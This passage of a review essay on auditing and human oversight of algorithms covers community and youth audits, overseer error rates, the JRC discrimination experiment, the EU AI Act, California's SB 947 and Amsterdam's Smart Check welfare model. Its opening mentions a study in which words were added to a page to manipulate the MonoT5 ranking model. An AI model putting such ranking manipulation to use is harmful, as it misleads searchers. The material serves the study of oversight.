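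Rezk and colleagues think that MonoT5's earlier success had made people trust it. This is plausible, but every group did the tasks in the same order, and everyone who saw the manipulated page had already seen MonoT5 do well. Participants may have been tired, or they may rarely examine the fifth result of any search. The biography also had some connection with Tylenol, since it ranked 17th before the manipulation. Researchers could test the trust explanation by showing the same five results to a second group and saying they came from the cruder program.

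The researchers did not ask search experts to do the task, so the result doesn't show that lay auditors do worse than experts. Someone who knew about this attack on MonoT5 would probably have recognised the added words, but a specialist in fairness might have missed them too.

### A community workshop without a comparison audit

Unlike most people in Jackson's and Rezk's studies, the 16 participants in *Queering the Audits* belonged to the community whose risks they were examining. The paper describes a 90-minute workshop that the organisation Queer in AI ran at a conference in 2025. Participants divided into groups of four, and each group spent 30 minutes on one case:

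- a therapy chatbot for queer young people
- a free chatbot that sells advertising based on what its users disclose
- a program that removes sexually explicit images from social media
- the work of people who label hateful material to train such programs

The groups used a worksheet to sort harms into four types. Content harms come from what a system produces, and conduct harms come from the behaviour it encourages. Contact harms concern the relationships it creates or cuts off, and contract harms concern the terms people have to accept. Researchers originally devised these categories for risks to children online. The groups also recorded the stage of the system's development at which each harm began, and all four groups traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data.

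Some of their points depended on knowing how queer people use these systems. The image moderation group asked whose norms defined "sexually explicit" and observed that people learn to censor themselves when they don't know the rules. The therapy chatbot group listed serious dangers but added that a flawed chatbot might still be better than nothing for a young person who has no supportive therapist or can't safely see one. An auditor who only counted bad answers could easily miss that possible benefit.

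*Queering the Audits* acknowledges that its workshop can't show that community auditors find harms that technical audits miss, because the organisers did not carry out a non-participatory audit of the same systems. They can say only that the harms identified are consistent with earlier research, which makes the findings more credible but less novel. The cases described types of system rather than particular products, so nobody could test whether a harm occurred.

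### Teenagers who audit AI

Two studies of teenagers did more to check what the auditors found. In the first, *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people aged 13 to 17 to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and Google's search suggestions. Breaking a system meant getting it to produce something they disagreed with or considered incorrect or potentially harmful.

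Several used knowledge that a professional auditor might lack. A girl who crocheted saw that generated pictures of crocheted clothes had no recognisable stitches, and another who knew a lot about sharks noticed that the species was wrong. Two tested the slang term "brain rot", which one said only people her age used.

The teenagers marked 32 entries in their logs as successes, and the researchers agreed with all 32. But the standard was generous, because anything a teenager disagreed with could count, and the researchers knew the teenagers' verdicts when they gave their own. Without an expert audit of the same systems, it isn't clear how many faults the teenagers missed or whether an expert would have overlooked the ones they found. The shark and the stitches were errors of fact and seem unlikely to have hurt anyone.

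Halfway through, the researchers gave a 15-minute lesson on harmful bias, with examples such as an image search for "secretary" that returned mostly White women. When the teenagers tried the same systems again, the share of their prompts about race, gender, occupation or other aspects of identity rose from 11.4 to 48.4 percent, while the share that checked facts fell from 16.7 to 4.7 percent. The lesson evidently worked, but without a control group we can't tell how much of the change came from practice. It also steered the teenagers towards biases that experts already study, which could make them less likely to find anything new.

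*Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a direct comparison with experts. In a two-week summer workshop at a science centre in the northeastern United States, 14 teenagers aged 14 and 15 audited the image model in Effect House, TikTok's software for making filters. The model generates a new picture from a photograph and a written prompt. Early on, a boy tried two prompts on the same photograph of a Black woman. "Tennis player" produced a White woman, and "basketball player" produced a Black man. The group decided to test whether the model reinforced stereotypes about gender, race and occupation.

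The teenagers chose 25 occupations, wrote four prompts for each and tried every prompt on 12 photographs, which produced 1,200 images. Working in six small groups, they then analysed the images. The researchers, who had experience of professional audits, later classified all 1,200 images themselves.

| Finding | Teenagers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenters who looked like men | 91.7% | 94% |
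| Rappers who looked masculine | 96% | 96% |
| Rappers with facial hair | 95% | 100% |
| Fast food workers who looked feminine | 80% | 75% |
| Priests who looked like men | 100% | 83% |

Each occupation had 48 images. If the teenagers and the researchers both counted all of them, they disagreed about one carpenter and eight priests. The teenagers' conclusions all pointed in the same direction as the researchers'. When three of the researchers first judged whether the model had changed a person's skin tone or exaggerated their gender, they agreed with one another only about half the time. After they replaced these questions with simpler ones, such as whether the person now appeared to be of a different gender, agreement rose to just over 80 percent.

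Five of the six groups of teenagers also noticed that the model changed people's apparent age, which wasn't part of the plan. Presidents and senators gained wrinkles, and students lost them. The researchers checked and found that wrinkles or grey hair had appeared or disappeared in 46.75 percent of the images, while the person's apparent race had changed in 13 percent. They knew of no other audit of bias in images that had examined age.

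Experts often start from an official list of occupations, but the teenagers also suggested jobs from their own lives, such as rapper and nail technician, which the researchers had not seen in any expert-led audit. Prompts about rappers changed a person's apparent race in 60 percent of images, far more than prompts about any other occupation. These are the best examples of lay auditors adding something that experts then confirmed.

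But the teenagers missed things too. They analysed only 13 of the 25 occupations, and only two groups reported on race, although it was part of their question. They also had a lot of help from the researchers, who provided the photographs, worded the final hypothesis from the teenagers' ideas and encouraged them to count what they saw.

The comparison shows that the teenagers interpreted their images well. It can't show what experts would have found in an audit of their own, because Morales-Navarro and colleagues only analysed the teenagers' images. A professional team with the same 28 hours might also have tested age, or found a fault that neither the teenagers nor the researchers thought of. The comparison also confirmed how the model changed people's faces, but it did not establish that the changes harmed anyone.

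### Comparisons with what experts already knew

Two earlier studies compared lay auditors' findings with biases that experts had already identified. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) introduced IndieLabel, a tool for auditing a widely used program that rates how toxic online comments are. Auditing the whole program would normally require a person to label thousands of comments. With IndieLabel, a user labels a small number, and software predicts how she would label the rest from ratings other people gave during the program's development. The tool then highlights the topics on which the program's ratings differ most from her predicted ones and helps her write a report.

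Seventeen people without technical training tried it. They found problems that formal audits had already identified and others that had received less attention. The audited program was too lenient towards veiled forms of hate and too harsh on slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed. An outsider might lack the knowledge to notice these problems. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, says the additional problems "hadn't been flagged before", which is a stronger claim than that of Lam and colleagues, who call them "underreported".

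Published audits are a useful benchmark because they show what experts reported. But those experts had their own questions and did not have IndieLabel. A new team of experts using it might have found the same problems, in which case the tool would deserve part of the credit. The extra findings also need to be checked, because they rely partly on predicted opinions. When the program's rating differs from a user's predicted label, the prediction may be wrong. Even if it is right, the studies of raters' backgrounds show that people often disagree about toxicity. A good check would be to have several members of the community concerned label a fresh sample of the disputed comments, without seeing the program's ratings or the user's report.

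*End-User Audits* used earlier research as its benchmark. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) instead used a short list of biases that they expected people to find, based on previous work and their own searches. They asked 23 people to search Google Images for five things: a librarian, a thug, one person nagging another, a beautiful woman and a wedding. The researchers expected, for example, that the images of thugs would show mostly Black men and that the weddings would be mostly Western and Christian.

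Participants usually identified the biases the researchers had in mind, and often named others. For example, many pointed out that the wedding pictures left out disabled people. The researchers accept that their list was incomplete, so, unlike Jackson and colleagues, they did not treat extra answers as mistakes. But they chose all five searches because they expected bias, and told participants that the study was about harmful bias. Including a fair search would have let them measure how often people see bias where there is none.

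For the next 14 days, participants kept a diary of possible harms they found online. Twenty-two of them sent 160 reports, 74 from their ordinary use of websites and 86 from deliberate searches. Eighty-four reports included some sign that an algorithm was responsible, and 126 included a written explanation of why the result was harmful. Only 77, or 48 percent, included both.

The 48 percent figure measures how fully people described a problem. It is not a measure of precision, because a badly written report can still be correct. The researchers invited people to report cases they weren't sure about and paid $5 per report, up to $30, so they had reason to expect some weak ones. To find out how many reports were correct, someone would have had to repeat the searches under controlled conditions.

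DeVos and colleagues then held four workshops where small groups examined some of the reports. To see whether people would notice, the researchers included some reports that did not describe an algorithmic problem and some that did not describe a harm. One group examined a search for "person with disability", which had returned mainly people with visible disabilities, such as wheelchair users. Such discussion can improve a report and expose a misunderstanding, but agreement within a group is weaker evidence than a repeated test. Similarly, the people who verified reports for Deng and colleagues judged whether a report made sense, not whether it was true.

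### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would compare teams of professional auditors, teams of people the system affects, and teams of lay people it doesn't affect. Every team would get the same system, information and number of hours. Without the unaffected teams, it would be unclear whether any good result for affected people came from their experience of the system or from their not being professional auditors. Both kinds of lay team would need the same training and similar levels of education and familiarity with computers.

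The organisers would plant faults in some copies of the system, as Rezk and colleagues did, and leave other copies unchanged. They could then calculate recall, because they would know which faults they had planted. The unchanged copies would show how often each kind of team raises a false alarm about those faults. Engineers and affected people should both design faults, because a test designed by only one group would favour that group.

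Teams would also report faults that nobody had planted, which matter most for testing the claim that lay auditors find something new. An editor would put all the reports into the same format and remove any clue to who wrote them. Independent testers would then try to reproduce each fault. A panel of experts and affected people would decide which of the confirmed faults were harmful and record its disagreements. This separates the factual question of what a system does from the question of whether it hurts people, which depends partly on values.

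The useful comparison is between what affected people would add to an expert team's findings and what a second expert team would add. Showing that affected people found some harms the first team missed wouldn't be enough, because a second expert team would probably find some too. Suppose a system has 40 harms, some of which are hard to recognise without local knowledge. An expert team finds each ordinary harm 60 percent of the time and each local one 5 percent of the time. A team of affected people finds each ordinary harm 30 percent of the time and each local one 50 percent of the time. If the teams work independently, the average results are as follows.

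| | 10 local harms out of 40 | 5 local harms out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| First expert team finds | 18.5 | 21.3 |
| A second expert team would add | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| A team of affected people would add | 8.4 | 6.6 |

Working alone, the affected people would find fewer harms than the experts in both cases (14 and 13). They would still be the better second team if there were ten local harms, but the worse one if there were five. These numbers are invented, and no study has measured the real ones. The better choice of second team may also differ between systems. A count of harms doesn't show how serious each one is, so the panel should rate severity as well.

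The experiment would have to be large. Members of a team influence one another, so the number of teams matters more than the number of people. If the number of new harms found per team has a standard deviation of 3, a common rule of thumb gives about 36 teams of each kind (16 × (3 ÷ 2)²) for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 2 between two kinds of team. That makes 108 teams across the three kinds. Having every team examine several systems could reduce this number, but each team would then take longer.

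The choice of system would also affect the result. Search engines, image generators and toxicity ratings are easy to study because anyone can try them. Lay auditors in these studies never tested a working welfare or hiring system, where people who have been through the process may have the most knowledge that outsiders lack. An agency could allow such a test by providing a copy of its software and a set of fictional claimants, so that teams could change one detail of a claim at a time without risking anyone's benefits.

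## Trained reviewers of individual decisions

An auditor can spend weeks comparing thousands of cases, while a human overseer usually has one case, one recommendation and a few minutes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for planning human oversight, gives the example of a program that transcribes job applicants' recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100 percent. If the program transcribes a qualified applicant's answers wrongly because of her accent and gives her 35 percent, an overseer can help her only by noticing that the score may be wrong, judging correctly that it is, and overriding it.

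### How an overseer can fail

Overseers often miss errors because they trust the machine too much. This automation bias can lead them to overlook a problem the system didn't flag, or to follow its advice despite evidence against it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites research in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Time pressure makes errors even harder to notice. An overseer who has to review 1,000 interview scores in a 40-hour week has 2.4 minutes for each, which is probably too little to watch the interview.

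An overseer who looks closely may still misjudge the case. Organisations often adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green cites experiments in which explanations of a system's reasoning made people trust its wrong recommendations more. Overseers also have their own prejudices. In several American jurisdictions, judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score.

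A correct judgement has no effect if the overseer can't act on it. A junior recruiter may formally have the right to override a score but need her manager's approval in practice. She may also expect blame if an applicant she approved despite a low score does badly in the job, whereas few managers would blame her for following the program.

### When overriding adds errors

Suppose that a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 are wrong. Overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it, and overriding a right one creates an error. An overseer who overrides 60 percent of the wrong recommendations and 20 percent of the right ones corrects 60 errors but adds 180, leaving 220 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as with no overseer. If she still overrides 60 percent of the wrong recommendations but only 5 percent of the right ones, she adds 45 errors and 85 decisions are wrong.

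In general, if she overrides a share h of the wrong recommendations and a share f of the right ones, the number of errors is

100 × (1 − h) + 900 × f.

She reduces the total only if h is more than nine times f, because there are nine right recommendations for every wrong one.

Telling an overseer to override more or less often only trades one kind of error for another. In signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, each case gives the overseer an uncertain impression of whether the recommendation is wrong, and she overrides it when her suspicion passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong recommendations but also overturns more right ones. The table compares the effect of changing only her threshold with the effect of getting better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

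| Overseer | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Original | 60% | 20% | 220 |
| Same ability, overrides more | 80% | 40% | 380 |
| Same ability, overrides less | 29% | 5% | 116 |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 60% | 5% | 85 |

With her original ability, the reviewer would leave about 98 errors even at the best threshold, where she would hardly ever intervene. Training is therefore worthwhile only if it makes her better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

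An overseer's job is harder when the system is more accurate. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the better overseer in the last row would correct 12 errors and add 49, leaving 57 instead of 20. An organisation should therefore test its overseers again when it upgrades the system.

These totals treat all errors as equally serious. If wrongly stopping a family's benefits does far more harm than wrongly paying them, an agency may reasonably accept many mistaken overrides of decisions to stop payment. But it still needs to know both rates. The original overseer makes 240 overrides and the better one 105, so a manager who only counted overrides might think the first was more careful. Green notes that some official guidance makes a similar mistake by treating frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human involvement isn't real.

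### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for performance at work. Each also decided how much of a 100-point loan to repay after an investment had turned it into 300 points.

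The researchers trained AI models to predict these results. The discriminatory models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The fair models excluded both traits.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair one and 477 a discriminatory one. All of them saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Those with an AI also saw how it had graded the applicant. The researchers told them whether their AI took gender and nationality into account, and that they could ignore its advice. Professionals could earn more by choosing applicants who solved more sums or repaid more of the loan.

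The professionals made little use of the AI's advice. Even when its grades most strongly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one.

| Average result | Applicants the professionals chose | Applicants the AI recommended |
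|---|---|---|
| Points repaid, discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Points repaid, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Points repaid, no AI | 109.1 | – |
| Sums solved, discriminatory AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Sums solved, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Sums solved, no AI | 59.1 | – |

Professionals without an AI did about as well as random choice. Having an AI didn't improve their decisions, although following its advice would have. Like the original overseer in the hypothetical example, they often disagreed with the AI, but not selectively enough.

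The professionals also did not prevent discrimination. The discriminatory AI made them less likely to choose Italians. Professionals without an AI tended to favour women, and the fair AI removed that tendency. The researchers' conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the discriminatory AI turned the preference for women into a bias against them. The more cautious, detailed analysis in the 2025 report describes a smaller bias towards women overall and a reversal among male professionals. In both accounts, the discriminatory AI moved choices towards men and the professionals did not stop it.

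Even with the fair AI, German professionals still favoured German applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether a fair AI could help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. For example, a recruiter might hire a man unless a woman seems at least two points better. If the woman's true quality is 7 and the man's is 6, the recruiter might overestimate the gap as three points without the AI and hire the woman. An accurate AI would show that the gap is only one point, and the recruiter would hire the man. The experiment gave no clear sign of this effect, because professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without an AI.

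An employer deciding whether to recruit overseers from affected groups can't assume that they will favour people like themselves on every trait. Without an AI, professionals in the experiment were less likely to choose an applicant from the other country, but both men and women tended to favour women. A panel of both nationalities might balance the preference for compatriots, but the experiment tested only individuals.

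This was a large study of working professionals, but it left out one of the main advantages a human overseer can have, which is information the AI lacks. The AI and the professionals had the same six facts about each applicant, so nobody could correct a grade using, for example, a reference from a former employer. Adding up numbers is also unlike most jobs, and the professionals had only a few euros at stake. The discriminatory AI's advice was more profitable than the fair AI's, so anyone who resisted it out of fairness could expect to lose money. Real employers may face the same conflict. In later interviews, 13 of the professionals generally put their company's interests ahead of challenging its norms.

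### What training would have to change

Gaudeul and colleagues told professionals how the AI worked but didn't train them to find its errors. Some interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the study by the same centre, recommends training staff to manage AI tools and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

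Earlier research is somewhat encouraging. Green cites studies in which training reduced automation bias, though neither training nor explicit instructions to check the machine eliminated it. He also cites experiments in which people did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's advice. This takes time, but it forces the overseer to look at the case and leaves a record of what she thought before the machine could influence her.

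Feedback is hard to provide in ordinary work. A recruiter who rejects an applicant never learns how well that applicant would have done the job. A trainer could provide feedback by adding past or invented cases with known answers to the overseers' work, including some where the AI's recommendation is wrong, and telling overseers afterwards which cases they misjudged. The cases should include errors that mainly affect one group, such as the misheard accents in the interview example, and people from that group could help write those cases.

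To find out whether the training worked, an organisation could randomly choose which overseers to train, then give everyone new cases under their normal time limits. It should compare how many wrong and how many right recommendations the trained and untrained overseers override, separately for each group of applicants. Asking overseers how they did would be a mistake. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, and those given the discriminatory AI rated their system as fair as the others did theirs. Lay auditors were also poor judges of whether their tools had helped.

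Training alone wouldn't give overseers more time or authority, or help them see errors that are invisible in a single case, like the bias in the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined. An organisation needs auditors to find such errors, and can then tell its overseers what to look for or, better, correct the system.

### Green's argument against relying on overseers

Green thinks rules on human oversight can do harm beyond the errors overseers miss. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that set out how people should oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having an official approve every output. Others rely on officials' discretion, or require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. He argues that these rules make flawed systems seem safe, and so help agencies justify adopting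 systems they ought to reject.

In a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing if they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If the scores can't change any sentence, using them is pointless, and if they can, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's worries about their accuracy and fairness.

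Oversight rules can also shift blame from those who put a system into use to those who operate it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had decided to put such a system into use.

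He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show in writing that the use is acceptable at all. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate they became. For the rest, the agency would consider how far the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could largely take over a decision that needs little discretion, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in a decision that needs a lot. In cases between these extremes, people would keep making the decision unless tests showed that the algorithm improved their judgement.

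The agency would also have to test whether people can oversee the algorithm, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it. After launch, it would monitor the officials' overrides for problems such as racial disparities. Before using the algorithm, it would have to publish its case for it and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval, after a public meeting, before using surveillance technology.

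### How far the argument goes

Green's tests assess whether the algorithm improves on what people decide by themselves, so they already account for the mistakes and discrimination of officials working without one. An agency might object that these officials have such failings, as the professionals without an AI did. That would be a fair objection if Green had compared the algorithm with a perfect decision-maker.

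Overseers also succeed sometimes. Green himself cites an evaluation in which staff using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the child welfare algorithm, overrode many of its errors. Recruiters have produced candidate lists with a fairer balance of men and women than an AI did alone, and combining recruiters with the AI produced the fairest lists. These results strengthen the case for testing each arrangement rather than assuming that every overseer will fail, since success in one office doesn't show that overseers elsewhere will succeed.

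He addresses the weaknesses of his second stage, public approval, less fully. A council may know too little to question an agency's evidence, and a majority may approve a system whose errors fall mostly on a minority. He acknowledges that getting the public to participate well is still an open challenge. Reserving a role for the people the system would affect could help, but only if they could influence the decision. Otherwise the hearing would be the kind of consultation that Arnstein criticised.

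Another reason to keep a human check is that someone about to lose a job or a benefit may want a person to hear her side and explain the decision. A reviewer can do that even if he corrects few mistakes, provided he has time to listen and can change the result. An official who only approves outputs can't, and a notice saying that "a human reviewed" the decision would then mislead the recipient.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

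The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

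This wording covers most of the ways an overseer can fail. "Support" could reasonably include enough time for each case, and "authority" should mean that the overseer can reject a recommendation without waiting for a manager's approval. But Article 26 sets no minimum hours of training and no test of competence. A deployer could give its staff a short course and never measure whether they override the right recommendations. That falls short of Green's demand for evidence. Article 26 also doesn't require overseers to be independent of the deployer, which is often their employer.

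The Act is unclear about what counts as a wrong recommendation. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that providers tell deployers how accurately a system should perform, but that under Article 14 overseers are also supposed to protect fundamental rights. If a hiring program meets its provider's definition of fairness and an overseer thinks that definition is wrong, it isn't clear whether she has to accept it. It would also be hard to prove that automation bias had influenced her decision. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to do so.

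Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The consolidated text in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July regulation left the sentence on competence and training unchanged. However, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the regulation weakened a separate, more general duty on AI literacy.

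### California's check on firing and discipline

California has adopted a narrower rule that will apply sooner. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025, but signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. The act takes effect on 1 July 2027 and forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss a worker (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). It doesn't require a human check on hiring decisions.

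If an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. This goes further than only requiring human involvement, because the reviewer's conclusion has a legal effect.

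The employer must also tell the worker in plain language that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. The worker can ask for a description of her data that the system used. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. Once they show that an employer used such a system to discipline a worker, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system. This makes violations easier to establish, because outsiders can seldom find out how a manager reached a decision. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees.

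The law's main weakness is that it doesn't require the reviewer to have any training, competence or independence. Beyond the effect it gives her conclusion, it doesn't protect her from a manager who wants a particular answer. It also lets her corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker for slow packing because a faulty scanner failed to record half his parcels. A reviewer who only rereads the scanner's log will find that it matches the recommendation. To discover the fault, she would have to ask the worker or his colleagues, which the law permits but doesn't require.

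## What happens to reviewers' findings

A reviewer who finds a fault usually can't correct it herself. Someone has to receive her report, be required to answer it, and have the power to change or stop the system. New York City's helpline misdirected most of the state auditors' test calls about hiring tools, so many real complaints would probably not have reached the right office. Under California's auditor laws, the company receives the report but can keep it private.

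A recipient with a duty to answer must say which findings it accepts, what it will change and why it rejects the rest. Journalists, courts and voters can then check its reasons and promises, though the duty doesn't force it to change anything. An agency may accept a finding but be unable to act on it. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that public contracts specify whether an institution can switch suppliers or shut a system down without losing essential data or services. Without such a clause, an agency may keep a faulty system because dropping it would mean losing data or services it needs.

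Some companies change their products without legal pressure. The maker of the hospital algorithm worked with the researchers who had exposed its bias, and Microsoft and IBM accepted the Gender Shades findings. But these companies could fix the faults and keep selling their products. A company has much less reason to cooperate when reviewers conclude that nobody should use its product.

### Advisory, delaying and blocking powers

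| Power | What the reviewers can do | How the institution can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Recommend a change | Ignore the advice, unless it has a duty to answer |
| Delaying | Hold up a decision for a fixed time or until someone runs a test | Wait, then go ahead |
| Blocking | Stop the system | Change the system, persuade the reviewers or appeal |

Advisory power is the easiest for institutions to grant, and it is the only power Lenhart's decision subject representatives would have. The power to delay helps only if something happens in the meantime, such as a test, a press report or an election. Only the power to block guarantees that an objection has an effect, but it also makes reviewers' mistakes the most consequential.

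Suppose a city's panel considers 100 proposed systems, 20 of them harmful. It objects to 80 percent of the harmful systems and 30 percent of the acceptable ones, which is 16 harmful systems and 24 acceptable ones. If the panel has a veto, 60 percent of the systems it stops are acceptable (24 of 40). If it can only demand a test of the systems it objects to, and the test is right 90 percent of the time, the city would stop about 14 harmful systems and two acceptable ones.

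These numbers are invented, and they apply only if the agency tests honestly and obeys the result. A veto makes more sense when reviewers can't rely on the agency to do so, when a mistake would be hard to reverse, or when they object on principle, since no test can show whether a city should profile benefit claimants. But a veto would let a small unelected panel overrule an elected government, which is probably why most cities reserve it for their councils.

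### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam tested an algorithm despite objections from the benefit recipients it had consulted, then abandoned it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the case, drawing on a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests for them on data that privacy law barred it from sharing.

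The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. That year the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better than the national government, which fell over the scandal in 2021.

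Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check would take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of faulty applications, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

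The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 variables, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid variables that could stand in for them, such as postal codes. They chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to individual variables. According to *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, one employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate it and a third would make the decision.

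Lighthouse Reports explains how the city defined fairness. Officials could have compared groups in several ways, and the results for the first version of the model depended on which comparison they chose.

| Measure, first version of the model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
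| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because a needless investigation hurts the person investigated, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. This choice was reasonable, but it was a value judgement and involved a trade-off. The figures imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data warranted investigation. With rates that far apart, the city faced the conflict between fairness metrics that Lenhart describes. The rates themselves may also have been biased, since they came from city staff's judgements.

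In May 2022 the city tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators checked those it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30 percent more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city had also tested its caseworkers in the same way, which is unusual, and found that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals instead.

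To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among applications that had warranted investigation, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones, and they did the reverse among the rest. The retrained model wrongly flagged similar shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the city corrected only for nationality. According to Lighthouse Reports, the retraining widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the last measure in the table.

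### What the benefit recipients objected to

The city's data protection officer, an outside privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. This advisory committee represented the roughly 35,000 Amsterdammers on welfare, and its 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates.

City staff first presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021, and two more meetings followed. After hearing the council's comments, staff reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, including age. The council members still opposed the experiment, and in March 2022 they wrote that it "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued" and stopped taking part. They argued that using an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of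 applications were fraudulent.

That figure roughly fits the city's numbers. Caseworkers flagged about 7 percent of people, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt when they have to repay money. But the Participation Council mainly objected to profiling poor people at all, and better accuracy could not resolve that objection.

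Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have supported Smart Check. He said there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may have been right that the council would never have supported it, but that is a poor reason to discount the members' objection, since they were asked because of their experience of the benefits system.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, reached a similar conclusion in early 2023. He warned that correcting for nationality alone could leave the model biased against groups such as migrant women. City council members had even less chance to object, because they learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. Council member Elisabeth IJmker said the city was informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

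### The pilot and the decision to stop

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The pilot lasted from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Smart Check led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

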